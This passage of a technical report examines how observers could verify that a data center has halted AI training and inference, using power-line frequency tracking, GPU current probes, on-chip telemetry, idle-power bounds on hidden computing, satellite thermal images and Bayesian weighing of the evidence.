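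The researchers borrowed a tracking method from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves. They divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculate the spectrum of each. The tracker then looks for a path through the 36 spectra, choosing one frequency in each frame, that stays bright without jumping around:

score = [sum of brightness along the path − penalty × total change in frequency] ÷ number of frames

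Here brightness is the logarithm of the power at the chosen frequency divided by the typical power in that frame. The penalty is 1 for each step of 0.0625 Hz. If the best path scores above a threshold, the detector reports training. In one example without a large training job, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected all the simulated training runs when the line drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. A simpler detector with a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Smaller training and fine-tuning jobs were running in the background in every test, so the detector had to determine whether the site's main job was training or inference.

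At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, a site that never trained a large model would set off about three alarms a day, because each day has 288 such periods. To solve this, the researchers combined the scores from a whole day into one test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training job.

#### Why a one-second average hides it

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, every reading from a one-second cycle includes one high phase and one low phase, so all the readings come out the same. In general, averaging over τ seconds leaves this fraction of a swing at frequency f:

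fraction left = |sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)|

Averaging over a tenth of a second leaves 98% of a 1 Hz swing, half a second leaves 64% and a full second leaves nothing. Training rounds slightly shorter or longer than a second still leave a faint trace after one-second averaging, so detection does not fall to zero. In the simulations, it was 94% with half-second averaging and 32% with one-second averaging. Taking readings only once a second cut detection to 33%. Some meters filter out fast changes before recording, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of frequencies.

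Ordinary grid records are too slow, since even Dominion's substation readings come about four seconds apart. An observer outside the fence could in principle look for training by taking faster readings with a magnetic-field sensor beside a power line. However, the simulations assume a tamper-evident meter that the observer owns and installs on the site's supply.

The results depend heavily on the simulation. The researchers based its model of training power on published measurements, but they devised the model of inference power themselves and did not check it against recorded power. When they simulated equipment between the chips and the meter that removed at least 90% of the fluctuation around 1.0–1.2 Hz, detection fell to 45–63%. Large batteries could flatten the load completely, and operators may install them simply because rapid power swings cause problems for the grid.

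Other computing can also produce a line. The researchers simulated two cases: a non-AI program that repeats in a similar cycle, and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. Their detectors classified at least 97% of these traces as training. Large batches of inference, such as those a company runs to test a new model on thousands of questions, may also have a regular cycle. A line is good evidence of synchronized work, but the observer needs other information to be confident that the work is training.

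### Current probes on a single chip

A sensor attached to one chip can detect far more than a meter for a whole building. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. The traces covered 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Training accounted for 510 traces, inference for 170 and non-AI work for 250.

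A program first decides whether a trace is AI or non-AI, then divides the AI traces into training and inference. It uses 30 features, such as the share of the fluctuation in each frequency band. None of them depends on total current, so the program cannot simply label high power as AI. On unseen language models, it sorted 97% of traces correctly into the three classes, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

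Training is easy to recognize mainly by the step at the end of each round when the GPU updates the model. Memory speed limits this step, so the GPU draws less power than during the heavy calculations before it. Nearly all the useful information is at frequencies below 20,000 Hz, and the program was still right 95% of the time with only about 38,000 readings a second. A practical sensor could therefore be much slower than the one in the experiment.

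#### AI and non-AI work

For detecting a halt, separating AI from non-AI work matters more than distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp report only the accuracy across all three classes, but the accuracy for AI against non-AI must be at least as high. Any trace the program classifies correctly among the three is also classified correctly as AI or non-AI, and confusing training with inference no longer counts as an error. The program therefore separated AI from non-AI work with at least 97% accuracy.

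The 97% accuracy is for all 930 traces, most of which came from training. It amounts to about 32 errors. If all of these were inference traces that the program labeled non-AI, it would have missed nearly a fifth of the inference. The true share is probably smaller, but the overall accuracy does not rule out poor performance on inference, which matters most here.

The tests also leave out much of what a halted site might run. Most of the non-AI workloads are single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers, copying memory or multiplying matrices. A weather model or a database combines many operations and could produce a different pattern. The inference traces cover only the reading of prompts. A chatbot also generates text, which depends more on memory speed and loads the GPU differently.

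Even a classifier with a good score makes many errors when the sensor runs continuously. One GPU produces 17,280 five-second traces a day, so a 3% error rate would mean about 500 errors a day. Combining traces helps if the errors are random, but not if one harmless program looks like inference every time it runs.

#### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia GPUs already measure their own power, temperature, memory use and other activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their program was 98.2% accurate at separating training from everything else, including inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs. It wrongly classified about 3% of these other workloads as training.

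This study provides better evidence than the current probe that a method can work on different equipment. When the researchers trained the program on one type of data center GPU and tested it on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. But the 98.2% result groups inference with mining and idle machines, so it does not show that the readings can tell the three apart. Rahman and Tajdari mention another system, WAVE, that distinguishes types of inference with 87–93% accuracy. Its much more detailed measurements add 1,200–5,300% to the running time, which makes it impractical for continuous monitoring.

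On-chip readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so an observer would need special hardware to guarantee that the readings are real. An external probe that the observer owns avoids this problem.

### Checking for anything undeclared

The programs described so far learn from labeled examples of training and other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a GPU will run, the observer records the current during that work, and a program later flags any current that looks different from that recording.

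Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours as it ran a small language model and other workloads. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and staying idle. A program learned only from recordings of this declared work, then scored how unusual each later five-second window was. It raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold, so a single odd window could not trigger one.

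On the test day, Kimpson inserted short periods of training into the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, which lasted from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already active at the start of 47 episodes, so those were a weaker test of detection speed.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the result is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The monitor raised no false alarms while the GPU was generating text, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, which overlaps slightly with the 0.66 to 0.71 range where training and non-AI work mostly scored.

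An alarm means only that the work is undeclared. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. An observer could not distinguish those programs from training by their scores. The observer would have to find out what caused the alarm, as a nuclear inspector investigates an unexpected reading before accusing a country of cheating.

The recordings must cover every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left out idle time and prompt reading, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Signatures can also vary from day to day. In a smaller test, the program used a short recording from one session and flagged 29% of text generation on other days. The observer should therefore record several sessions and make sure the operator runs only declared work during them.

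Kimpson also tested two programs that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled every window he recorded during prompt reading as training, while the other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time. He used the same model of GPU as they had, but a different language model and measuring setup. An accuracy of 97% in one laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to the error rate elsewhere, especially if the observer cannot first test the program on known work at the same site.

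In these studies, most attempts to disguise training failed. A few greatly reduced detection, but they often made training much slower or required much more computing.

### From finding training to checking a halt

To check a company's claim that it has shut down a chatbot, an observer mainly needs to detect inference. Most of these methods are designed to flag training and allow inference. Neither the site-level tracker nor the program that uses on-chip readings is supposed to raise an alert when a chatbot is running. The lack of an alert from either would mean that the company was probably not training a large model, but the chatbot could still be serving millions of people.

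The table shows which distinctions each kind of sensor can support:

| Sensor | Time resolution | What it can help distinguish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Hours to weeks between images | High power use from very low power use | What kind of computing is running |
| Utility meter or line sensor | 1 minute to 1 hour | A daily rhythm from a flat load, and mining that responds to prices from steady computing | Inference from cloud services, and steady AI work from scientific computing or other mining |
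| Fast meter on the site's supply | At least 2 readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less | Synchronized training from inference, in simulations | Inference from non-AI work, and training from other work with a regular cycle |
| Readings from the chip | 1 second | Training from inference, mining, scientific computing and idle machines | Inference from non-AI work |
| Current probe on one GPU, using labeled examples | 10 million readings a second, or about 38,000 with slightly lower accuracy | Training, prompt reading and simple non-AI operations from one another | Text generation and complete non-AI programs |
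| Current probe on one GPU, using recordings of declared work | About 200,000 readings a second | Declared work from anything else | Whether undeclared work is AI |

Only the current probes come close to separating inference from other computing, and they require access to the machines. A rival state watching from outside could use only the methods in the first two rows, or perhaps the third if a sensor beside the power line proved fast enough. It could see that a load had changed, and a meter could help set an upper bound on how much computing remained, but neither the change nor the meter reading would show what kind of computing it was.

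The last method could be adapted to check for a halt if the operator agreed to leave the machines idle. The observer would record idle time and treat everything else, including inference, as undeclared. Kimpson did not test this arrangement, but his results suggest it could work. When the recordings contained only text generation, the monitor flagged all the idle windows, so the two produce different signals. But idle time was less consistent than text generation. Even when the recordings included idle time, the monitor flagged 9% of idle windows on one day and 0.1% on another.

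A halt makes the observer's job easier in one respect, because "idle" can be the only entry on the list of permitted work. A company still running dozens of AI models would need to declare and record all of them. A cloud provider would face an even harder task after a halt, since its customers may start new programs every day. The method would constantly flag harmless work, so the observer would need a program that could recognize inference itself.

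The observer would not need a probe on every chip. If a fraction p of the chips are running AI and the observer monitors n chips at random, the chance of monitoring at least one that is running AI is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips at the Example site were running AI, 59 probes would give a 95% chance of detecting it. If only 1% were, or 1,000 H100-equivalents, the observer would need 299 probes for the same chance. These figures assume that the probes always recognize AI work and that the operator cannot keep it off the monitored chips. They also cover only the chips the observer knows about, so inspectors would first need to count every machine in the building.

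## Idle machines that keep drawing power

Machines left on after a halt can look as if they are still running AI, so an operator that has not halted can claim that its machines are only idle. Honest operators have several reasons to leave machines on, a few of which can keep the load close to its working level.

### Why operators leave machines on

An operator that expects to resume work soon will want to keep its models loaded. Vadari found that loading a 7-billion-parameter model took 30 seconds on an H100 and about 11 seconds on two other GPUs. Users would notice such a delay, and a server that is off also needs time to start up. The study includes a formula for how long a model can wait before keeping it loaded takes more energy than reloading it:

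break-even time = loading power × loading time ÷ extra idle power

If loading a model takes 30 seconds at 100 to 300 W and keeping it loaded adds 50 W to idle power, unloading it saves energy whenever it would otherwise sit idle for more than one to three minutes. Operators might therefore leave a model loaded for weeks to keep it ready, or because they neglect to unload it, but not to save energy. The 14 commercial H100s in the study were idle in 99.7% of the readings. Half of them had a program loaded and drew an average of 146 W, about twice as much as the others.

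Switching equipment off also carries risks. Some servers may fail to restart after a long shutdown. Abrupt changes in load can also stress transformers and backup power supplies and trip protective devices, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes utilities' limits on how fast a site's load may change and how far it may swing within a short time. Utilities also compare planned with actual power use every 5 to 15 minutes, and a site that departs too far from its plan may have to pay a penalty. These rules could explain why a load falls slowly over minutes or hours, but not why it stays high for weeks.

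### Filler work and power floors

Operators have a reason to use extra power on purpose during large training jobs, which is to smooth the load. The synchronized chips can make a site's load swing by tens of megawatts about once a second. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the fluctuation in one large job was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, close to the natural frequencies of some power-grid equipment. Repeated swings at such a frequency can grow larger. In January 2019, a disturbance of only about 200 MW from a faulty gas-fired generator in Florida caused such oscillations across the grid until the generator went offline.

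One remedy is to store energy in each rack when the chips need little power and release it when they need more. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the company's GB300 racks have capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. In a training test, power supplies with this storage cut the peak demand on the grid by 30%. A GPU drawing 1 kW would use up 65 joules in less than a tenth of a second, so the capacitors can smooth rapid swings in demand but can't hide that a workload has stopped.

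Another remedy is filler work, running unneeded calculations whenever the real job pauses. A program that Choukse and colleagues built could raise a GPU to its full rated power while slowing the real job by less than 5%. Ardestani and colleagues describe a version at Meta that runs continuously and backs off when training needs the chip. It can draw nearly 800 W per GB200 GPU, so running it on all 83,000 GPUs at the 150 MW site they studied would draw about 66 MW before cooling. Operators turn the program on as a setting of the training job, so it would presumably stop when the job does.

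Nvidia has also built power smoothing into its newer chips. On the GB200, an operator can set a minimum power level of up to 90% of the chip's rated power, and a stop delay, which is how long the chip stays at that level after its work ends. The GB300 has a "power burner" that keeps power draw constant when work stops, then gradually reduces it if no work resumes.

This feature could make a halted site look busy for a while. Suppose the Example site's chips had a floor of 65% of their rated power, the level in one of Choukse and colleagues' tests. A GPU rated at 700 W would draw 455 W with no work to do, and its share of the rest of the idle server would add about 150 W. The site's load would be about 74 MW, or about 94 MW with a 90% floor, compared with 80 MW during ordinary inference. In either case, an observer judging by load alone would wrongly conclude that the site was still running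 AI workloads.

An honest operator would have good reason to turn off power smoothing soon after a halt. At 74 MW, the site draws 44 MW more than it needs with its machines idle and no program loaded, which costs about $1.6 million a month at $50 per megawatt-hour. The feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, whereas Oracle puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Power smoothing is therefore a plausible explanation for a high load in the first hours after a halt, but a poor one several weeks later.

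Filler work is also a better explanation for continued power draw at a training site. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create repeated power fluctuations like those from training. A site that only serves chatbots therefore has little need for continuous filler work.

Filler work can be AI work. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026), from the engineering company M.C. Dean, proposes running real inference jobs when a training job pauses to save its progress. In simulations of a small, isolated grid with drops of 1 to 3 MW, this reduced the largest frequency disturbances by 42–62%. The method uses power that artificial filler would waste, but an operator that kept running those inference jobs would not have halted its AI work. An observer told that the remaining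 load is "only smoothing" would still need to know what the filler is.

### The same power, different amounts of work

When the load does fall and the operator says that only idle power is left, the observer needs to know how much work the remaining power could support. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied this question for a single chip, assuming a power meter that the operator cannot alter. They write the chip's power as:

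P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power the chip draws regardless of its workload. The observer measures only P, and the same reading could come from many operations that each use little energy or a few that each use a lot.

In tests on an Nvidia A100, an older data center GPU, multiplying matrices took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this difference came from the number format, since 32-bit numbers took about 13.5 times as much energy as 8-bit ones. The values of the numbers changed the energy use by a factor of 1.9, partly because a string of zeros makes fewer transistors switch.

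The researchers' measure of the remaining uncertainty is β (beta). It is the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading cannot exclude, divided by the most computing the chip could do in the same time using the number format the operator declares. If β is 0.1, for example, hidden work equal to a tenth of that capacity could be running. Their upper limit for β is the smaller of two quantities:

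energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F_max)

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the declared work as a share of the chip's capacity, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could take, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in P₀, F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format, and γ is how many times faster it runs in the hidden format. As the declared work increases, the energy limit rises because the observer is less sure how much energy that work should take, and the time limit falls because the chip has less time left for anything else.

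If declared work uses a 16-bit format and hidden work uses an 8-bit format, which runs twice as fast on an A100, β is at most 1.16. It reaches this limit when declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses the faster format. The limit is cautious because it combines the worst value of every unknown, and there may be no real job that can reach all of those values at once. In the researchers' tests, hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity stayed within the energy that honest work could have used, so the true worst case under their assumptions lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

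Additional checks and assumptions reduce the limit:

| What the observer knows or assumes, each line adding to the one above | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from running it again on trusted hardware | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as a tested part of a language model | 0.071 |
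| The chip has a program loaded throughout, which narrows the range of P₀ | 0.059 |

β falls to 0.34 only if the observer also knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for verifying clock speed is ready for use. Without that knowledge, β stays at about 1. The drop to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the hidden work, and the observer may be unable to check that assumption.

### When the declared work is zero

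An operator that claims to have stopped declares no work, so h is 0 and the first part of the energy limit is also 0. The observer then needs to know only how much power the chip draws when idle, not how much energy declared work takes.

Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100 in five idle states. Its power ranged from 62.9 W before any program had started to 96.2 W just after heavy work. Allowing for a meter error of 5% either way widens this to 59.8–101.0 W, a range of 41.2 W. They do not report a value of β for a halt, but one follows from their formula:

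β = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² J × 312 × 10¹² operations per second) ≈ 0.26

An A100 that appears idle could therefore be doing work equal to at most about 26% of its declared capacity. This limit is for a single chip doing the arithmetic that used the least energy in the measurements. That arithmetic was multiplying 8-bit zeros, which uses 0.51 picojoules and produces nothing useful.

Real inference would do less computation with the same power. The researchers also tested one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, on real text using mostly 8-bit arithmetic. Each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules, which lowers β to about 0.05. Other useful computing might take less energy than that layer, so 0.05 is an example, not a firm limit.

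A chip serving only a few users may be even less efficient. When Wang and colleagues measured H100s, halving the number of requests from 32 to 16 reduced a GPU's power by only 8%. If each further halving had the same effect on their curve's index, a GPU handling one request at a time would draw about 150 W more than an idle one with the model loaded. Continuous inference on a chip should therefore be clearly visible on that chip's own meter. An hour of work might not be visible in a daily average, so the observer needs frequent readings.

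The 41.2 W range is also too wide for a halt that lasts days, because the highest reading was temporary. The chip's power fell from 96.2 to 76.5 W over five readings as it settled. When the researchers used the median for each idle state, the range narrowed to 23.9 W, which would reduce β from 0.26 to 0.15.

The uncertainty may be greater for a whole site, however. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a building with thousands of chips, where the meter also records cooling and electrical losses. They tested only one GPU model and could not control its clock speed.

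Even without those complications, the Example site's idle IT power could be 22 MW with no program loaded or 27 MW with models loaded. If an observer measures 27 MW, every chip could be idle with a model loaded. But about 6,400 H100-equivalents could also be working at full power while the rest sit idle with no program loaded, because each working chip adds about 0.78 kW over its idle power. Or 27,000 could be running with the other machines off.

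### "Switched off" and "on but idle"

A claim that everything is off is much easier to test. With everything off, the Example site should draw about 5 MW. A reading of 10 MW would mean roughly 4 MW was going to computing equipment, which would contradict the claim whatever that equipment was doing. If the operator instead says the machines are on but idle, and the observer expects 30 MW, a reading of 35 MW proves little, because loaded models could account for the extra 5 MW.

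A restart is also easier to notice if the machines are off. Turning them all back on would raise the load from 5 MW to at least 30 MW before any AI work began. Idle machines with models loaded can resume work almost at once, and the load would rise only slightly if a small share of them did.

The table assumes that the observer can measure all the power the site uses, including any it generates itself:

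| What the operator says | Load at the Example site | What the load supports | AI work it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everything is off" | 5 MW | Nearly all the servers are off | About 2,600 H100-equivalents, if the fixed overhead is really 2 MW |
| "The machines are on but idle" | 36 MW | The site is using much less computing power than before | 6,400 H100-equivalents with the rest idle, or 27,000 with the rest off |
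| "The chips are holding a 65% power floor" | 74 MW | Very little | Most of the site's ordinary inference |

If an operator claims that its machines are on but idle, the simplest way to settle the claim is to ask the operator to switch them off. If the operator has a good reason to refuse, the observer needs to know how much power that site's own equipment draws when idle. Switching off one hall for an hour while the others stay idle would measure this directly, provided someone trustworthy confirmed that the hall had been idle beforehand.

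Grid companies may soon hold some of this information. In a May 2026 industry alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC urged them to record each large site's expected minimum and maximum load, how fast its load can change, and how much of it goes to training, inference or other uses. NERC also urged them to test new sites at full load and no load, where possible, with the computing equipment installed and operational. The no-load test could give a useful idle baseline if the servers stay on. But the alert does not make these steps mandatory, and a rival state would still need access to the records.

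Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a trusted measurement of idle power would leave only about 8.5 W of meter error on an A100. With no declared work, their formula then gives a β of about 0.05 for the arithmetic that uses the least energy and 0.01 for the language-model layer.

To find out what the remaining power is used for, the observer needs access to the machines. One option is to use the current probe that Kimpson tested, along with recordings of the idle chip. The probe detects only fluctuations faster than 34 Hz, so it would complement a power meter, which measures total power. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings, because any AI work included in them could later pass as normal. They should also occasionally run a known AI job to check that the monitor still raises an alarm. The equipment would also need improvement, because the tested setup had no filter to remove very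 high frequencies, and interference from them could have been up to 13 times as strong as the idle signal.

Network traffic provides a separate check, since a chatbot has to receive requests and send answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that devices approved by both sides log a random sample of the data passing between racks, servers or perhaps individual chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. Idle machines should exchange little beyond routine maintenance data, so heavy traffic between them would need an explanation. The gateway would not detect undeclared computers.

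Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven already include inspectors who can enter the site, while only four include sensors or other checks outside the chips.

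## Combining the signals into a judgment

An observer without inspectors at the site can easily read the evidence to fit what they already believe. The best protection is to decide what a halt should look like before seeing any readings taken after the supposed halt.

### Writing the prediction down first

The observer first establishes a baseline over at least several weeks, to include weekends and a range of weather. This requires load data if they are available, thermal images from calm nights, and a list of every power line, generator and battery that could supply the site. Suppose that during this period the Example site draws an average of 80 MW and its chillers are about 6.7 °C warmer than their surroundings.

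The operator then announces a halt and says the machines are on but idle, with their models loaded. If that is true, the load should fall to about 36 MW and the chillers should be about 3 °C warmer than their surroundings. If the operator has stopped only half the inference and switched off the freed servers, the load should be about 42 MW. The observer might therefore treat a four-week average of 39 MW or less as support for the claim. But an average far below 30 MW would need an explanation, because the machines could not draw so little if they were all on. Some might be off, or the site might have another source of power.

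An observer who saw a reading of 41 MW before setting the limit could easily find a reason to set it at 42. It also helps to choose the measurements in advance. If an observer makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

### Waiting out the other explanations

The observer should ignore the first day after the halt, then average the load over whole weeks and use thermal images from before dawn. Waiting rules out several other explanations for a low reading:

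| Other explanation for a low reading | How long it could last | What could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| A crashed training job | Minutes to hours | Low readings on later days |
| Backup batteries | Hours | Low readings on later days |
| A power cut to help the grid | Usually hours | Low readings in mild weather with cheap electricity |
| Backup diesel generators | As long as fuel arrives | No fuel trucks or hot exhaust |
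| A move to another power line | Indefinitely | Readings from every line into the site |
| An on-site power plant | Indefinitely | Cold generators and no gas deliveries |
| Throttling or a partial shutdown | Indefinitely | Little that an outsider can measure |

After four weeks, an observer who has checked the lines and generators is left mainly with the last explanation, which more images and load data will not rule out.

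If the load is higher than predicted, the operator may say that the excess goes to power smoothing or other computing. Power smoothing is hard to believe after several weeks. If the operator claims other computing, the observer can at least ask whether that work makes sense for the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

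### How far the evidence moves the odds

Evidence supports a halt if it is more likely when the AI work has stopped than when some of it continues:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AI has stopped ÷ chance of the evidence if AI continues)

The chances in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them at real data centers:

| Event at the Example site | Condition | Illustrative chance |
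|---|---|---|
| Power use has really fallen to about 36 MW | All AI work has stopped | 90% |
| Power use has really fallen to about 36 MW | Some AI work continues | 15% |
| A night image shows cool chillers | Power use has fallen | 95% |
| A night image shows cool chillers | Power use has not fallen | 20% |
| The load record shows about 36 MW | Power use has fallen | 95% |
| The load record shows about 36 MW | Power use has not fallen | 5% |

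The 15% allows for an operator that has throttled its work or kept some servers busy and switched off the rest. The 20% allows for wind, thin cloud and changes in fan speed, and the 5% for a power supply that the observer has missed. The chance of one cool image is then:

if AI has stopped: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ 0.88

if AI continues: 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.20 ≈ 0.31

The image multiplies the odds of a halt by about 2.8, so an observer who began at 50% confidence should now be at about 74%.

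One cause could produce five cool images, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds by 2.8 for each image, or by about 170 in total. Suppose half of the 20% comes from a lasting cause, such as new fan settings that make the chillers look cool every night, and the other half from passing causes such as wind. Five cool images would then multiply the odds by only 3.5.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Confidence in a halt, starting from 50% |
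|---|---|---|
| One cool image | 2.8 | 74% |
| Five cool images, with a possible shared cause | 3.5 | 78% |
| A load record of about 36 MW | 4.6 | 82% |
| The load record and one cool image | 5.7 | 85% |
| The load record and five cool images | 5.8 | 85% |
| Certainty that power use has fallen to 36 MW | 6.0 | 86% |

Adding thermal images to the load record raises confidence by only three percentage points, because both measure the site's power use. Once the observer is fairly sure that power use has fallen, more evidence of the drop adds little. Even perfect measurements of power use could multiply the odds of a halt by at most 6, because low power use has a 90% chance after a real halt and a 15% chance if AI workloads continue.

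The conclusion also depends on the initial estimate. An observer who first gave the operator only a 20% chance of being honest would raise that to 59% after seeing the load record and all five images.

If the operator switched the machines off, the low power reading would change the observer's estimate far more than another month of images would. Suppose the chance of a 5 MW load is 95% if the AI work has stopped and the machines are off, but only 2% if the operator is still running AI there. A reliable reading of 5 MW would multiply the odds that the work has stopped by about 48, raising the observer's probability from 50% to 98%.

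If the machines stay on, the observer needs evidence about the computing itself. A fast meter like the one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* could help detect training, but detecting inference would require probes attached to the chips.

### Accepting, rejecting or asking for an inspection

How confident the observer needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the AI work has stopped, and assume that an inspection would settle the question. The observer should then:

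accept if (1 − p) × cost of missing continued AI work < cost of an inspection

reject if p × cost of a false accusation < cost of an inspection

and ask for an inspection in between. If missing continued work is 20 times as costly as an inspection, and a false accusation is 10 times as costly, the observer should accept above 95% and reject below 10%. At the Example site, 85% calls for an inspection if the machines are idle, while 98% is enough to accept if they are off. These costs are mostly political, so two governments could reasonably reach different decisions from the same readings.

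A load that stays at 36 MW for weeks is enough to reject a claim that everything is off, but not a claim that only the AI workloads have stopped.

The operator may also refuse an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the parties could presume a refusal to cooperate means a violation, or define the refusal itself as one. Without such a rule, a refusal is weaker evidence, because an honest company or government might also refuse in order to protect trade or military secrets.

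### What a small error could hide

Even after an observer concludes that a site has halted, some chips could still be running within the margin of error. If the observer's estimate of the Example site's IT power is uncertain by 10 MW, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the site's capacity, could run at full power undetected. At a campus with 1 GW of IT power, an uncertainty of 5% would allow about 50,000.

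A draft treaty shows how much that could matter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in AI training. This is a deliberately low limit, about a third of the computing used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. An H100 can do about 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second in the 8-bit format common in training. If training achieves half that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in:

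10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 0.5 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or 1.2 days

The 50,000 at the campus would need less than six hours. A 10 MW error that looks small next to an 80 MW baseline could therefore hide a serious violation of such a treaty.

The problem grows as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. With chips two years newer than the H100, the same 10 MW could support about 26,000 H100-equivalents. Trusted measurements of idle power would reduce the margin, but Kimpson and colleagues' limit on hidden computing covers only a single chip.

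### Data centers that nobody is watching

Because AI work can move to another site, the observer also needs to know how much of the world's AI computing is under observation. Epoch AI estimated that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, which would leave 21% to 70% at sites outside the database. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a significant amount of computing. A listing means only that someone knows where a site is, so the observer would still need a baseline for it.

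Sales records cover more chips than photographs do. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited figures from Epoch AI linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to tell which building it is in.

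Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW and may fail below that. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, where a row of cooling towers looks out of place. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, a data center can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment.

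The 10 MW figure comes largely from one test of an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to locate the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies might find smaller data centers. They also think that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Judging whether a small data center has stopped its AI work would be even harder than finding it.

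### How much weight to give remote signals

The strongest argument for satellites is that a country can use them without the consent of the country it is checking. Wasil and colleagues class remote sensing and energy monitoring as national technical means, which don't require this consent. But this is fully true only of satellites, since drones need access to airspace and power monitoring usually needs the utility's help.

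Satellite images are also cheap compared with a data center. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that a recent, sharp image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Buying one a week at $3,000 each would cost $156,000 a year. The Example site would cost about $3.8 billion to build, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Thermal images may cost more than ordinary ones, but probably not enough to change the comparison.

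Large-scale deception is difficult too, because a site using tens of megawatts has to get the power from somewhere and release the heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that hiding from satellites may require help from outside companies, whose employees could report it.

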